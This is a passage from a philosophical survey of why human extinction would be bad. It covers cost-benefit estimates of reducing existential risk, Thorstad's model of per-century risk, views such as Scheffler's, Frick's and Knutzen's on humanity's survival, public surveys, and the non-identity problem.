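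### Counting only people now alive

The deaths of people already alive may be reason enough to prevent extinction. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) estimated the value of preventing extinction if potential people count for nothing. At the time, 7.6 billion people were alive, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died at once, each would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion years of life in total.

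Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or about 0.01% in any one year, and supposed that $1 billion would reduce one year's risk by a hundredth. This would save around 330,000 years of life in expectation, at about $3,000 per year of life. Lewis's model, which treats the inputs as uncertain, gives an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

By this estimate, preventing extinction is more cost-effective than much additional health care in rich countries but less cost-effective than the best global health programmes. If malaria nets save a child's life for $4,000 and the child lives another 50 years, each year of life costs $80, less than a hundredth of Lewis's average. Someone who thought the risk of extinction was ten times as high, and ten times as easy to reduce, would find preventing it about as cost-effective as malaria nets. The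 disagreement would then be about these facts rather than about whether unborn people count.

A person who counts only those alive today also has less reason to prevent an extinction in 2100 than an earlier one, because most of those people will have died by then anyway. Other person-affecting views count everyone who will exist regardless of what we do. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years, which would harm the people alive when it exploded. Even those views don't count the people who would otherwise have lived after the explosion.

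Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a more demanding conclusion for the United States government. They consider global catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, whether or not anyone survives. They start from estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the same period at 5%. Together these estimates imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

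They propose a programme that includes vaccine prototypes, better laboratory security, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Their calculation runs as follows:

- The programme costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- With 330 million Americans, and at least five in every nine people dying in a global catastrophe, it saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
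- The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

So the benefits exceed the costs even without counting foreigners or later generations. Shulman and Thornley's own best estimate of the risk reduction is five times larger.

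The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The case for this figure rests on imagining a large set of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That claim is a judgment that no experiment could test. If the true figure were below about one in 1,300, the benefits to living Americans would not cover the $400 billion cost, at least with the low value of a life and the high discount rate.

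Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters would reject a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. Such a government would have to accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require much smaller sacrifices and, in their view, would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

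Counting only the living therefore supports spending far more than governments do now, but it gives extinction no special status. A catastrophe that killed five billion people would be about 60% as bad as one that killed all 8.2 billion. This accounting excludes Parfit's second loss, so a measure that only helped a few survivors to rebuild, such as a remote refuge, would be hard to justify. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges if citizens become willing to pay for them out of concern for the long-term future.

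### Thorstad's objection

Multiplying 10¹⁶ lives by one percentage point assumes that humanity will last for a billion years if it survives the present danger. It may not if other dangers follow. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model adapted from Ord to show how much this assumption matters.

Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

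*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting any later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings the century itself, worth *v*, and the expected future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and these add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is worth the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by what survival brings:

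*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but there is less future to gain because another disaster will probably follow. Even eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) is worth only one additional century.

If the risk is 20% per century, a cut of one percentage point removes a twentieth of it, which in the model is worth a twentieth of a century. At ten billion lives per century, as in the Earth-bound scenario, that is 500 million lives, compared with 100 trillion in the earlier sum. This is about six times the 82 million living people, so future lives would still count for more but would no longer overwhelm every other consideration. The value would return to 100 trillion lives only if the risk in every century after this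 one were one in a million.

In Thorstad's model, a high risk of extinction weakens the case for making preventing extinction an overwhelming priority, though people who think humanity is in great danger often believe the opposite. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, for example, is worth a hundred times more if the risk is 0.2% per century than if it is 20%.

Thorstad tests several changes that might support the larger estimates. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of the present century and *r* is the risk per century. At a 20% risk, a reduction of a tenth is then worth half of the present century. Without growth in value, reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century. These changes raise the value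 of reducing risk, but they do not make it astronomical while the risk stays high.

### The reply that danger may pass

Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the risk will not stay high. Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, the risk might fall to a very low level and stay there.

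In Thorstad's version of the model, the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, after which the risk falls permanently. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now has a second benefit, because it raises the chance of reaching safety. If *V* is the value of a safe future, this benefit is

*r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *fV*.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected survival. If the high-risk period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction adds less than half a century, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

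The original conclusion holds again if the perilous period is short and almost complete safety follows. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then one in a million per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 8,000 centuries, or 80 trillion lives. This is close to the 100 trillion obtained by simply multiplying Bostrom's figure.

Both sides can accept this mathematics, but they disagree about whether risk will fall so far and so soon. Technology has made the present dangerous, and Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many citizens to protect as they do. That might make it take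 extinction more seriously, but not thousands of times more seriously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's model gives an economic reason for optimism. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so it becomes rational to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Engineered viruses, for example, come from advances in technology, and some safety technologies create new risks. A method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also direct one towards it. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perilous period by managing other risks.

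Longtermists reply that they don't need to show that safety is likely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the objection works only if we are almost certain that risk will never fall close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

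This reply is strong. If there is only a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million after two centuries, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is still worth about 800 billion lives, nearly 10,000 times the number of living people it saves. However, Thorstad's model shows that the vast numbers depend on a claim about safety over a million centuries. Nobody has much evidence for that claim, and a high estimate of present danger doesn't support it.

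### Whether the future would be good

All of these figures are positive only because of the third step, that future lives will be good on balance. If the average future life contained more suffering than happiness, each additional century would make things worse, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 100 trillion bad lives.

Bostrom points out that moral and technological progress could make future lives considerably better than today's, which disease and poverty often spoil. But a population that could last for a billion years might spend much of that time under tyranny, and we know very little about what the lives of digital minds would be like. Greaves and MacAskill accept that preventing extinction would not be good in expectation if the future were bad in expectation. They return to the example of a permanent takeover, since making a future less bad is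 worthwhile even if it would have been better for nobody to exist in it.

The answer also depends on how to weigh happiness against suffering. Some longtermists prioritize preventing future suffering over ensuring that future generations exist. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. With those weights, a future with three times as much happiness as suffering would be worse than no future. MacAskill still expects good things to be common enough that increasing them is generally more important than preventing vast suffering, though he is far from certain.

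### Whose values the calculation contains

Cremer and Kemp object to treating this kind of calculation as a neutral measure of risk. They argue that the most influential work on existential risk combines three uncommon beliefs, a combination they call the Techno-Utopian Approach. These beliefs are transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans developing into a new kind of being; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being; and strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp complain that this approach treats people as containers for value, to be filled with happiness and multiplied.

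Cremer and Kemp cite surveys to show how rare these beliefs are. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. When an association of transhumanists surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they worry about a small group, concentrated in a few elite universities and backed by very rich donors, advising governments on behalf of humanity. Someone who believes that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake might recommend exceptional measures that could themselves be dangerous.

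Greaves and MacAskill claim that strong longtermism follows from a much wider range of moral views than total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp consider the non-utilitarian case weak for now. On extinction, Greaves and MacAskill's concession about person-affecting views supports their critics, because most of the calculated loss depends on an assumption about population that many people reject. But this objection applies only to the future lives. Shulman and Thornley's argument uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis and citizens' willingness to pay, so someone can accept it while rejecting strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and the population assumption.

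### Improving the future instead of securing it

Some longtermists now doubt that extinction should be their main concern. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that for risk-neutral utilitarians who hold the total view, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether strong longtermists should focus on existential risk alone.

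In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that longtermists should treat improving the future that survivors will have as a priority comparable to ensuring survival. He calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a permanent loss of control. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

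Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future if it did. The expected value is then 8% of that best future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without improving the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of extinction.

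The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. MacAskill measures the future against what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, so a world without war, poverty or disease might still score very low. Many people would consider such a world nearly as good as any could be. If they scored it at 90%, making survival certain would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8, so survival would be the larger problem. MacAskill and his co-author, Fin Moorhouse, defend the low figure by arguing that a truly excellent future is a narrow target. A rich and peaceful civilisation could still commit a moral catastrophe that its members failed to recognise, as past societies did.

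MacAskill also argues that people already have strong selfish reasons to prevent extinction, so they are more likely to neglect the quality of the distant future. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and deciding carefully who will control resources in space.

It is much less clear that anyone today can improve the distant future in a lasting way. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, so he claims only that work on improving the future and work on survival have roughly comparable priority. He also accepts that special obligations to people now alive generally favour work on survival.

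## Views on which humanity's survival matters in itself

Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die contentedly in old age. The total view implies that this would be bad, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that adding happy people makes the world better. Many people reject that assumption and still think human extinction would be a great loss.

The total view has another weakness. In the abstract of a paper, published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia might contain more happiness overall than a utopia. Yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a reason, independent of total happiness, to want humanity to survive.

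### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the life of other people on Earth after one's own death. He imagines two ways of losing it. In the first, you live out your natural life, but an asteroid destroys the Earth 30 days after you die. In the second, which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, all humans have become infertile. The infertility case is the better test, because the asteroid would also cut short the lives of your younger friends and relatives, which would upset you anyway.

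According to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, Scheffler predicts that we would react to either scenario with "profound dismay" and that our lives would lose much of their meaning. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists activities he thinks we would stop valuing, including medical research, political activism and protecting the environment. More tentatively, he adds art, history, theoretical physics and the pleasures of food and sex. It is much easier to see why people would abandon research that might take a century to produce a cure than why they would stop enjoying food.

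Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years. We know this, and we still care about our work. In the infertility scenario, the only difference is that no strangers will take our place. If this would take away our lives' purpose when our own mortality does not, then in some ways the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Scheffler's "The Afterlife"* explains that Scheffler tries to infer what people value from how they would react. His argument therefore depends on a prediction that could be wrong, since people might adapt to universal infertility as they do to other terrible news. Some of the dismay may also be about the way humanity ends in his examples, and someone appalled by an asteroid strike might accept a gradual, dignified end.

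In later work, Scheffler argues that we are attached to humanity as a particular form of life with its own history, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. On this account, even an unforeseen extinction would destroy something we have reason to preserve, although nobody would have suffered the psychological trauma of expecting it, which contractualists already count.

### Frick on humanity's final value

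Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, thinks we have reason to preserve humanity because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not only for what it produces. Frick thinks natural wonders and great works of art also have this kind of value, and that the appropriate response to humanity's value is to sustain humanity into the future.

Frick's view gives us a reason to ensure that there are future generations, but no reason to make them larger. Similarly, a person who values tigers as a species has a strong reason to save the last few hundred, but need not want twice as many once the species is safe. If ten million people could keep humanity going as securely as ten billion, the smaller population would serve just as well. Frick's reason for preserving humanity therefore doesn't depend on the enormous population estimates that longtermists use.

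Frick's view appeals to people who think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, an idea the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. Frick also discusses Broome's objection to it, which a small example can illustrate:

- In world A, Ann exists alone, with a welfare of 10.
- In world B, Ann still has 10, and Ben also exists, with 5.
- In world C, Ann has 9 and Ben has 7.

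If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since Ben gains more than Ann loses and the two are more equal. So C is not worse than A either. If it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But Ann is worse off in C than in A, and the only other change is the supposedly neutral addition of Ben. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to Ann.

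Anyone who combines Frick's view with neutrality has to answer this objection. But the claim that humanity has final value doesn't require neutrality, and a person who also counts future happiness could treat that value as an additional reason to prevent extinction.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, compares views that include an additional value of this kind with a view that counts only the welfare of future lives. Fanciullo concludes that we have reason to prefer the welfare view, although the others seem more plausible at first. Frick's view faces a difficulty if humanity survives in permanent misery. If humanity's value doesn't depend on how people's lives go, there is still some reason to prolong that future. Frick can reply that the misery outweighs this reason, but then needs a way to weigh the two.

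### What we might owe the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that letting humanity die out would wrong our forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many of those forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and ending humanity would make their sacrifices less morally worthwhile. They reason that someone who makes a sacrifice for your good entrusts you with a duty to get as much value from it as possible, and that you wrong them if you fail.

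This argument, unlike Frick's, identifies particular people whom extinction would wrong, so it appeals to those who think every wrong must have a victim but don't believe that people who never exist can be victims.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose contractualism gives no weight to the unborn, replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. Suppose a woman died in 1943 fighting for her country's freedom, and three generations have since lived there freely. If humanity then came to a peaceful end, it would be odd to say that her sacrifice had failed, though it would have achieved less than it might have. Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without enough support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. Without this assumption, it is hard to see what benefits the last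 generation would be wasting.

She also doubts that we can be obliged to do something merely because it would make someone's sacrifice more worthwhile. If your parents spent their savings on your piano lessons, you may owe them gratitude, but you don't have to become a pianist. A duty to have successors would demand far more than a duty to become a pianist.

### Unfinished projects

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is sceptical that we owe debts to the dead but thinks our history gives us a different reason to continue. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it had been exciting and some long-term endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science. Our ancestors took about a million years to progress from one style of stone tool to the next, but gene editing came only a few centuries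 after the discovery of cells.

Knutzen distinguishes the value of moving towards a worthwhile goal ("progress-value") from the value of keeping something going ("perpetuation-value"). People can make progress towards completing science because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Art arguably has no such goal, so although it may be valuable to keep making art, it makes no sense to ask how close we are to finishing. Scheffler's account relies mainly on perpetuation-value, so a future in which culture never changed would largely satisfy it.

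To separate progress from welfare, Knutzen compares two futures in which people are equally well off on average. One lasts longer, and so contains more total welfare, but has little cultural development. In the shorter one, humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Someone could reasonably choose the shorter future because it is more meaningful.

Knutzen doesn't think that the pursuit of justice gives us a reason to continue the species. Our duty to make sure that nobody goes hungry, for example, is a reason to feed whoever exists, not to create more people. By contrast, finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe might be a reason to continue the species.

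Knutzen's argument would no longer apply once humanity had completed every worthwhile project. Knutzen accepts this limit and offers the argument as only part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, questions whether the argument is distinct from concern for welfare. The projects that make individual lives meaningful include creating art, adding to knowledge, and improving the lives of people and animals. If humanity's history is meaningful in the same way, the reasons to prolong it look much more like the welfare-based reasons that Knutzen wanted an alternative to.

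### Lenman's doubt about timing

Humanity will die out eventually, so preventing extinction can only mean postponing it. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when extinction happens. Some generation has to be the last, and delay only changes which people belong to it.

Lenman doesn't think we should be indifferent to human extinction, however. People want successors who will think about them and their work, just as many want children to whom they can leave something they value. This wish is decent and ordinary, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. If we knew that our successors would suffer terribly, it would be wrong to create them merely to satisfy this wish.

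Lenman's position is close to Scheffler's, since both start from what living people care about. A wish for successors gives each generation a reason to want the next one, but it doesn't imply that a human history of a million years is better than one of ten thousand.

Frick has to show that it is better for something with final value to last longer. We would rather a Vermeer burned in 500 years than tonight, but largely because people could look at it in the meantime. That reason doesn't apply to humanity, which has no outside audience. Knutzen can explain more easily why the date of extinction matters, at least until humanity's important projects are complete. If humanity had died out in 1600, for example, it would have missed nearly all of modern science.

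### Torres's classification

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI killing everyone within a week, while remaining sceptical that this will happen. Nearly everyone would agree that it would be bad at least because of the suffering and early deaths. Torres calls this the consensus view and divides moral positions according to what they add to it:

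- On **equivalence views**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct.
- On **further-loss views**, Being Extinct is an additional source of badness.
- On **pro-extinctionist views**, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who believe this oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would suffer or die early, so this case separates the first two groups. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, puts contractualism in the first group, and the total view, Jonas's ethics and unfinished-business arguments in the second. The table extends the classification to the other views.

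| View | Would a painless extinction that everyone chose be bad or wrong? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | No, because it would breach nobody's rights | Equivalence |
| Fair shares between generations | No, because no successor would receive too little | Equivalence |
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | No, because nobody would have a complaint | Equivalence |
| Person-affecting welfare view | No, because it would be worse for nobody | Equivalence |
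| Total view | Yes, if future lives would be good on balance | Further loss |
| Jonas | Yes, because no responsible creatures would remain | Further loss |
| Scheffler | Yes, because it would end something people are attached to | Further loss |
| Frick | Yes, because humanity has final value | Further loss |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | Yes, because it would wrong earlier generations | Further loss |
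| Knutzen | Yes, while important projects are unfinished | Further loss |
| Lenman | Not impersonally, though people may have reason to regret it | Closest to equivalence |

Some of these placements are approximate. On the justice view, a few people who risk everyone's lives for profit commit a wrong beyond causing suffering and death, but that wrong occurs before extinction, so it doesn't make Being Extinct any worse. The total view becomes pro-extinctionist if future lives would be bad on balance. Among the legal texts, UNESCO's 1997 commitment to the perpetuation of humankind comes closest to a further-loss view.

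People who hold further-loss views also disagree about the size of the loss, and they need not accept Parfit's claim that it outweighs the first 99% of deaths.

### What people say when asked

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), the source of the British findings on Parfit's comparison, provides the fullest evidence on ordinary people's judgments. Participants who ranked the outcomes from best to worst as expected (no catastrophe, 80% dead, everyone dead) then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

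The plain question had four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity went on to have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", after a period of recovery if 80% had died.

The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

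| Version | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would be lost afterwards. The results for zebras and sterilisation support this, because people presumably feel less strongly about the immediate harm in those cases. However, the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample.

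The version describing a very good future changed answers the most, but it is hard to say why. Participants given that version read that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which people answering the plain question may have doubted. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some may have been thinking of lost happiness and others of the losses that concern Scheffler and Knutzen.

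The 23% also doesn't measure the share of British people who hold a further-loss view. Someone who thought extinction involved a moderate further loss could still consider the first 80% of deaths worse. And 17% of those who saw the plain version didn't give the expected ranking, so the researchers didn't ask them the second question.

More recent surveys suggest that further-loss beliefs are common. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, though they did not repeat the three-outcome comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said yes, close to the 78% of Americans who had called extinction bad in the 2019 research. Between 7% and 9% thought it would be good. When Americans rated possible reasons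 why it would be bad, the strongest included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. On average, participants considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering.

But Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight social priorities, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The training made no difference to how highly they prioritised preventing extinction.

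These surveys are limited evidence on the moral question. If many people change their answer when reminded that extinction would end humanity's future, they may have overlooked this at first, which would make their first answer weak evidence against Parfit. But they may also have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers expected. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but being good at such puzzles doesn't make someone right about ethics. The near-unanimity of people who work on existential risk doesn't settle the question either, since they may have chosen that work because they already held this view.

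Survey evidence matters more to Scheffler's argument than to Frick's. Scheffler makes a claim about what people value, so a survey finding that most people would carry on happily with their work in an infertile world could count directly against it. Frick claims that humanity has final value, which could be true even if most people denied it.

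## Whether people who never exist can be harmed

On the total view, extinction is bad mainly because it prevents good lives. Critics object that this loss has no victims, because the people who would have lived those lives never exist. Philosophers have often approached this dispute through the related non-identity problem, which concerns people who *will* exist but would not have existed if we had acted differently. Several promising answers to that problem do not help with extinction.

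### The non-identity problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of Parfit's in which a community can either conserve its natural resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people will be slightly better off for two centuries. After that the quality of life will be much lower, though life will still be worth living. Depletion seems wrong because of what it does to the later people, but the following argument implies that it does nothing bad to them:

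1. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few months later, they would have had somebody else.
2. A large policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation.
3. Because life under depletion is worth living, depletion is not worse for these people than never existing.
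4. A choice can be wrong, or make an outcome worse, only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist.

The argument concludes that depletion is not wrong. Parfit calls its biological premise the Time-Dependence Claim in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), part of *Reasons and Persons*. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka called the same fact the "precariousness" of existence. His *The Paradox of Future Individuals* credits Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with discovering the argument independently.

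Carter (2001), in *Can We Harm Future People?*, sets out Schwartz's version of the argument, which attacks the claim that bad policies leave "our descendants" worse off. Schwartz argues that the claim is false if it refers to particular individuals, because they would not have existed without those policies. If it means instead that a future society will have a lower standard of living, whoever its members are, Schwartz replies that there is no ethical reason to prefer a policy that is better for a society but not for any person in it. Carter adds that if the argument works, we can't benefit distant generations either, because cleaning up the environment would only replace one set of future people with another.

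The argument is hardest to accept in a pair of Parfit's examples, which Carter also describes. One woman has an illness that would disable any child she conceived now, but she could avoid this by waiting two months. Another plans to conceive in a few months and can prevent the same disability by having treatment first. Suppose neither does so. The second woman's child is worse off than the same child would have been with treatment, but the first woman's child is not worse off, because waiting would have produced a different child. Most people think both women acted equally badly, but if harm means making a particular person worse off, only the second woman has harmed anyone.

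A few philosophers accept the argument's conclusion. David Boonin, for example, thinks our intuitions mislead us because a low quality of life is usually a sign that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that in this case it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who understand this distinction still think depletion is wrong.

### Different people and no people

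In the depletion case, people will exist whatever the community does. Those who live with the exhausted soil would never have been born without the depletion policy, so it is unclear how they can have a complaint against it. Extinction raises a different problem, because afterwards no one exists to live badly or to complain.

Most people's judgments about having children reflect this difference. They would criticise a woman who could have had a healthy child by waiting two months and didn't, but they wouldn't criticise her for having no children. A principle that explains the first judgment may therefore imply nothing about the second. Three ways for humanity to end show where each problem arises:

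- **Extinction in 2035.** An engineered virus kills everyone.
- **Extinction in 2300.** Governments now adopt a policy that makes life a little easier for over 270 years and then kills everyone. No one alive in 2300 would have existed without it.
- **A peaceful end.** Everyone freely stops having children, and the last people die in old age.

| | Extinction in 2035 | Extinction in 2300 | Peaceful end |
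|---|---|---|---|
| Who could complain? | Everyone who dies | Those who die, if they can object to a policy they owe their lives to | Nobody |
| Rights view | Breach of the right to life | Probably a breach of the right to life | No breach |
| Justice view | Unfair to those who bore the risk without the benefits | Unfair to the last generation | No unfair share |
| Person-affecting welfare view | Very bad | The policy is worse for nobody | Worse for nobody |
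| Total view | Very bad, mostly because of lost future lives | The same | Bad, if future lives would be good |

Extinction in 2035 hardly raises either problem. At about 130 million births a year, roughly seven in eight of the victims are already alive and would lose years they would otherwise have had. Some of the others may owe their existence to the decision that led to the disaster. But if someone releases the virus in 2035, all the victims exist by then, so the release makes each of them worse off in the ordinary sense.

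Extinction in 2300 is a larger version of Parfit's Risky Policy, from his essay *The Further Future* (1983). A community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. It picks the one that gives people a somewhat higher standard of living, and two centuries later that policy causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. On the person-affecting view, the policy is good for the people who enjoy its benefits and not bad for the people it kills, so there is no objection to it even if the catastrophe ends humanity.

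The rights view handles this case better. In the same essay, Parfit points out that someone who leaves a man-trap on their land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not exist when they set it. The people of 2300 will have a right to life, as the Maastricht Principles recognise, and the policy kills them. On the justice view, the policy is unfair because earlier generations took the benefits and left the last one the catastrophe. We can judge this by comparing the generations with one another, without asking how the last generation would have fared under another policy.

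The non-identity problem also applies only to complaints against the people who made the original decision. If officials in 2299 could have prevented the catastrophe and did nothing, their victims have an ordinary complaint against them, because those victims were already alive.

In his 1974 essay *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined humanity ending peacefully after the whole world converts to an ascetic religion that requires sexual abstinence. He believed that future generations have rights against us, but only "contingent" ones, which protect interests they will have if they come into being. They have no interest in coming into being, so they have no right to it. He concluded that the suicide of our species would be "a deeply moving tragedy", but would violate nobody's rights.

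### Do the replies cover people who never exist?

The main replies to the non-identity problem are meant to explain what is wrong with depleting resources. Most also explain what is wrong with killing everyone in 2300, but few apply to a peaceful extinction.

**Harm as falling below a threshold.** On this account, we harm a person if we cause them to live below some decent level, whether or not they could have lived above it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin supports the broader idea that harm need not leave anyone worse off. In her example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The bar has harmed you, even if owning it leaves you better off overall. Other philosophers set the threshold at a normal quality of life, or list states that are bad to be in, such as pain, disease and early death.

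A child whom the policy kills at five in 2300 would fall below almost any threshold for quality of life, but a woman whom it kills at 80 after a happy life might not. A list of bad states can more easily count her death as a harm. But everyone who is born will suffer some pain and eventually die, so such a list needs a further rule about when creating a person is wrong. Neither version applies to people who never exist, because they have no quality of life and are not in any state. Someone could count non-existence as a life at level zero, but then every couple who used contraception would be harming a child.

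James Woodward and others argue that an act can violate a person's rights without making that person worse off, even if the person would not have existed without it. Kavka imagines a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. On this view, the couple still violate the child's right not to be a slave. Woodward compares this to an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. If the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, the agent has saved the man's life but still violated his rights.

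Carter objects that this reply only restates the problem if the main right of future people is a right not to be harmed, and harm means being worse off. The objection is much weaker against a right not to be killed or enslaved, since we can tell whether someone has killed a person without comparing that person's life with an alternative. Parfit's more serious objection is that if people are glad to be alive, perhaps we should assume they would waive the right, as we assume that an unconscious patient would consent to urgent heart surgery. But surgery helps the patient, whereas the catastrophe of 2300 does not help its victims. They exist because the policy affected who met whom, and they could reasonably be glad of that effect while objecting to the deaths.

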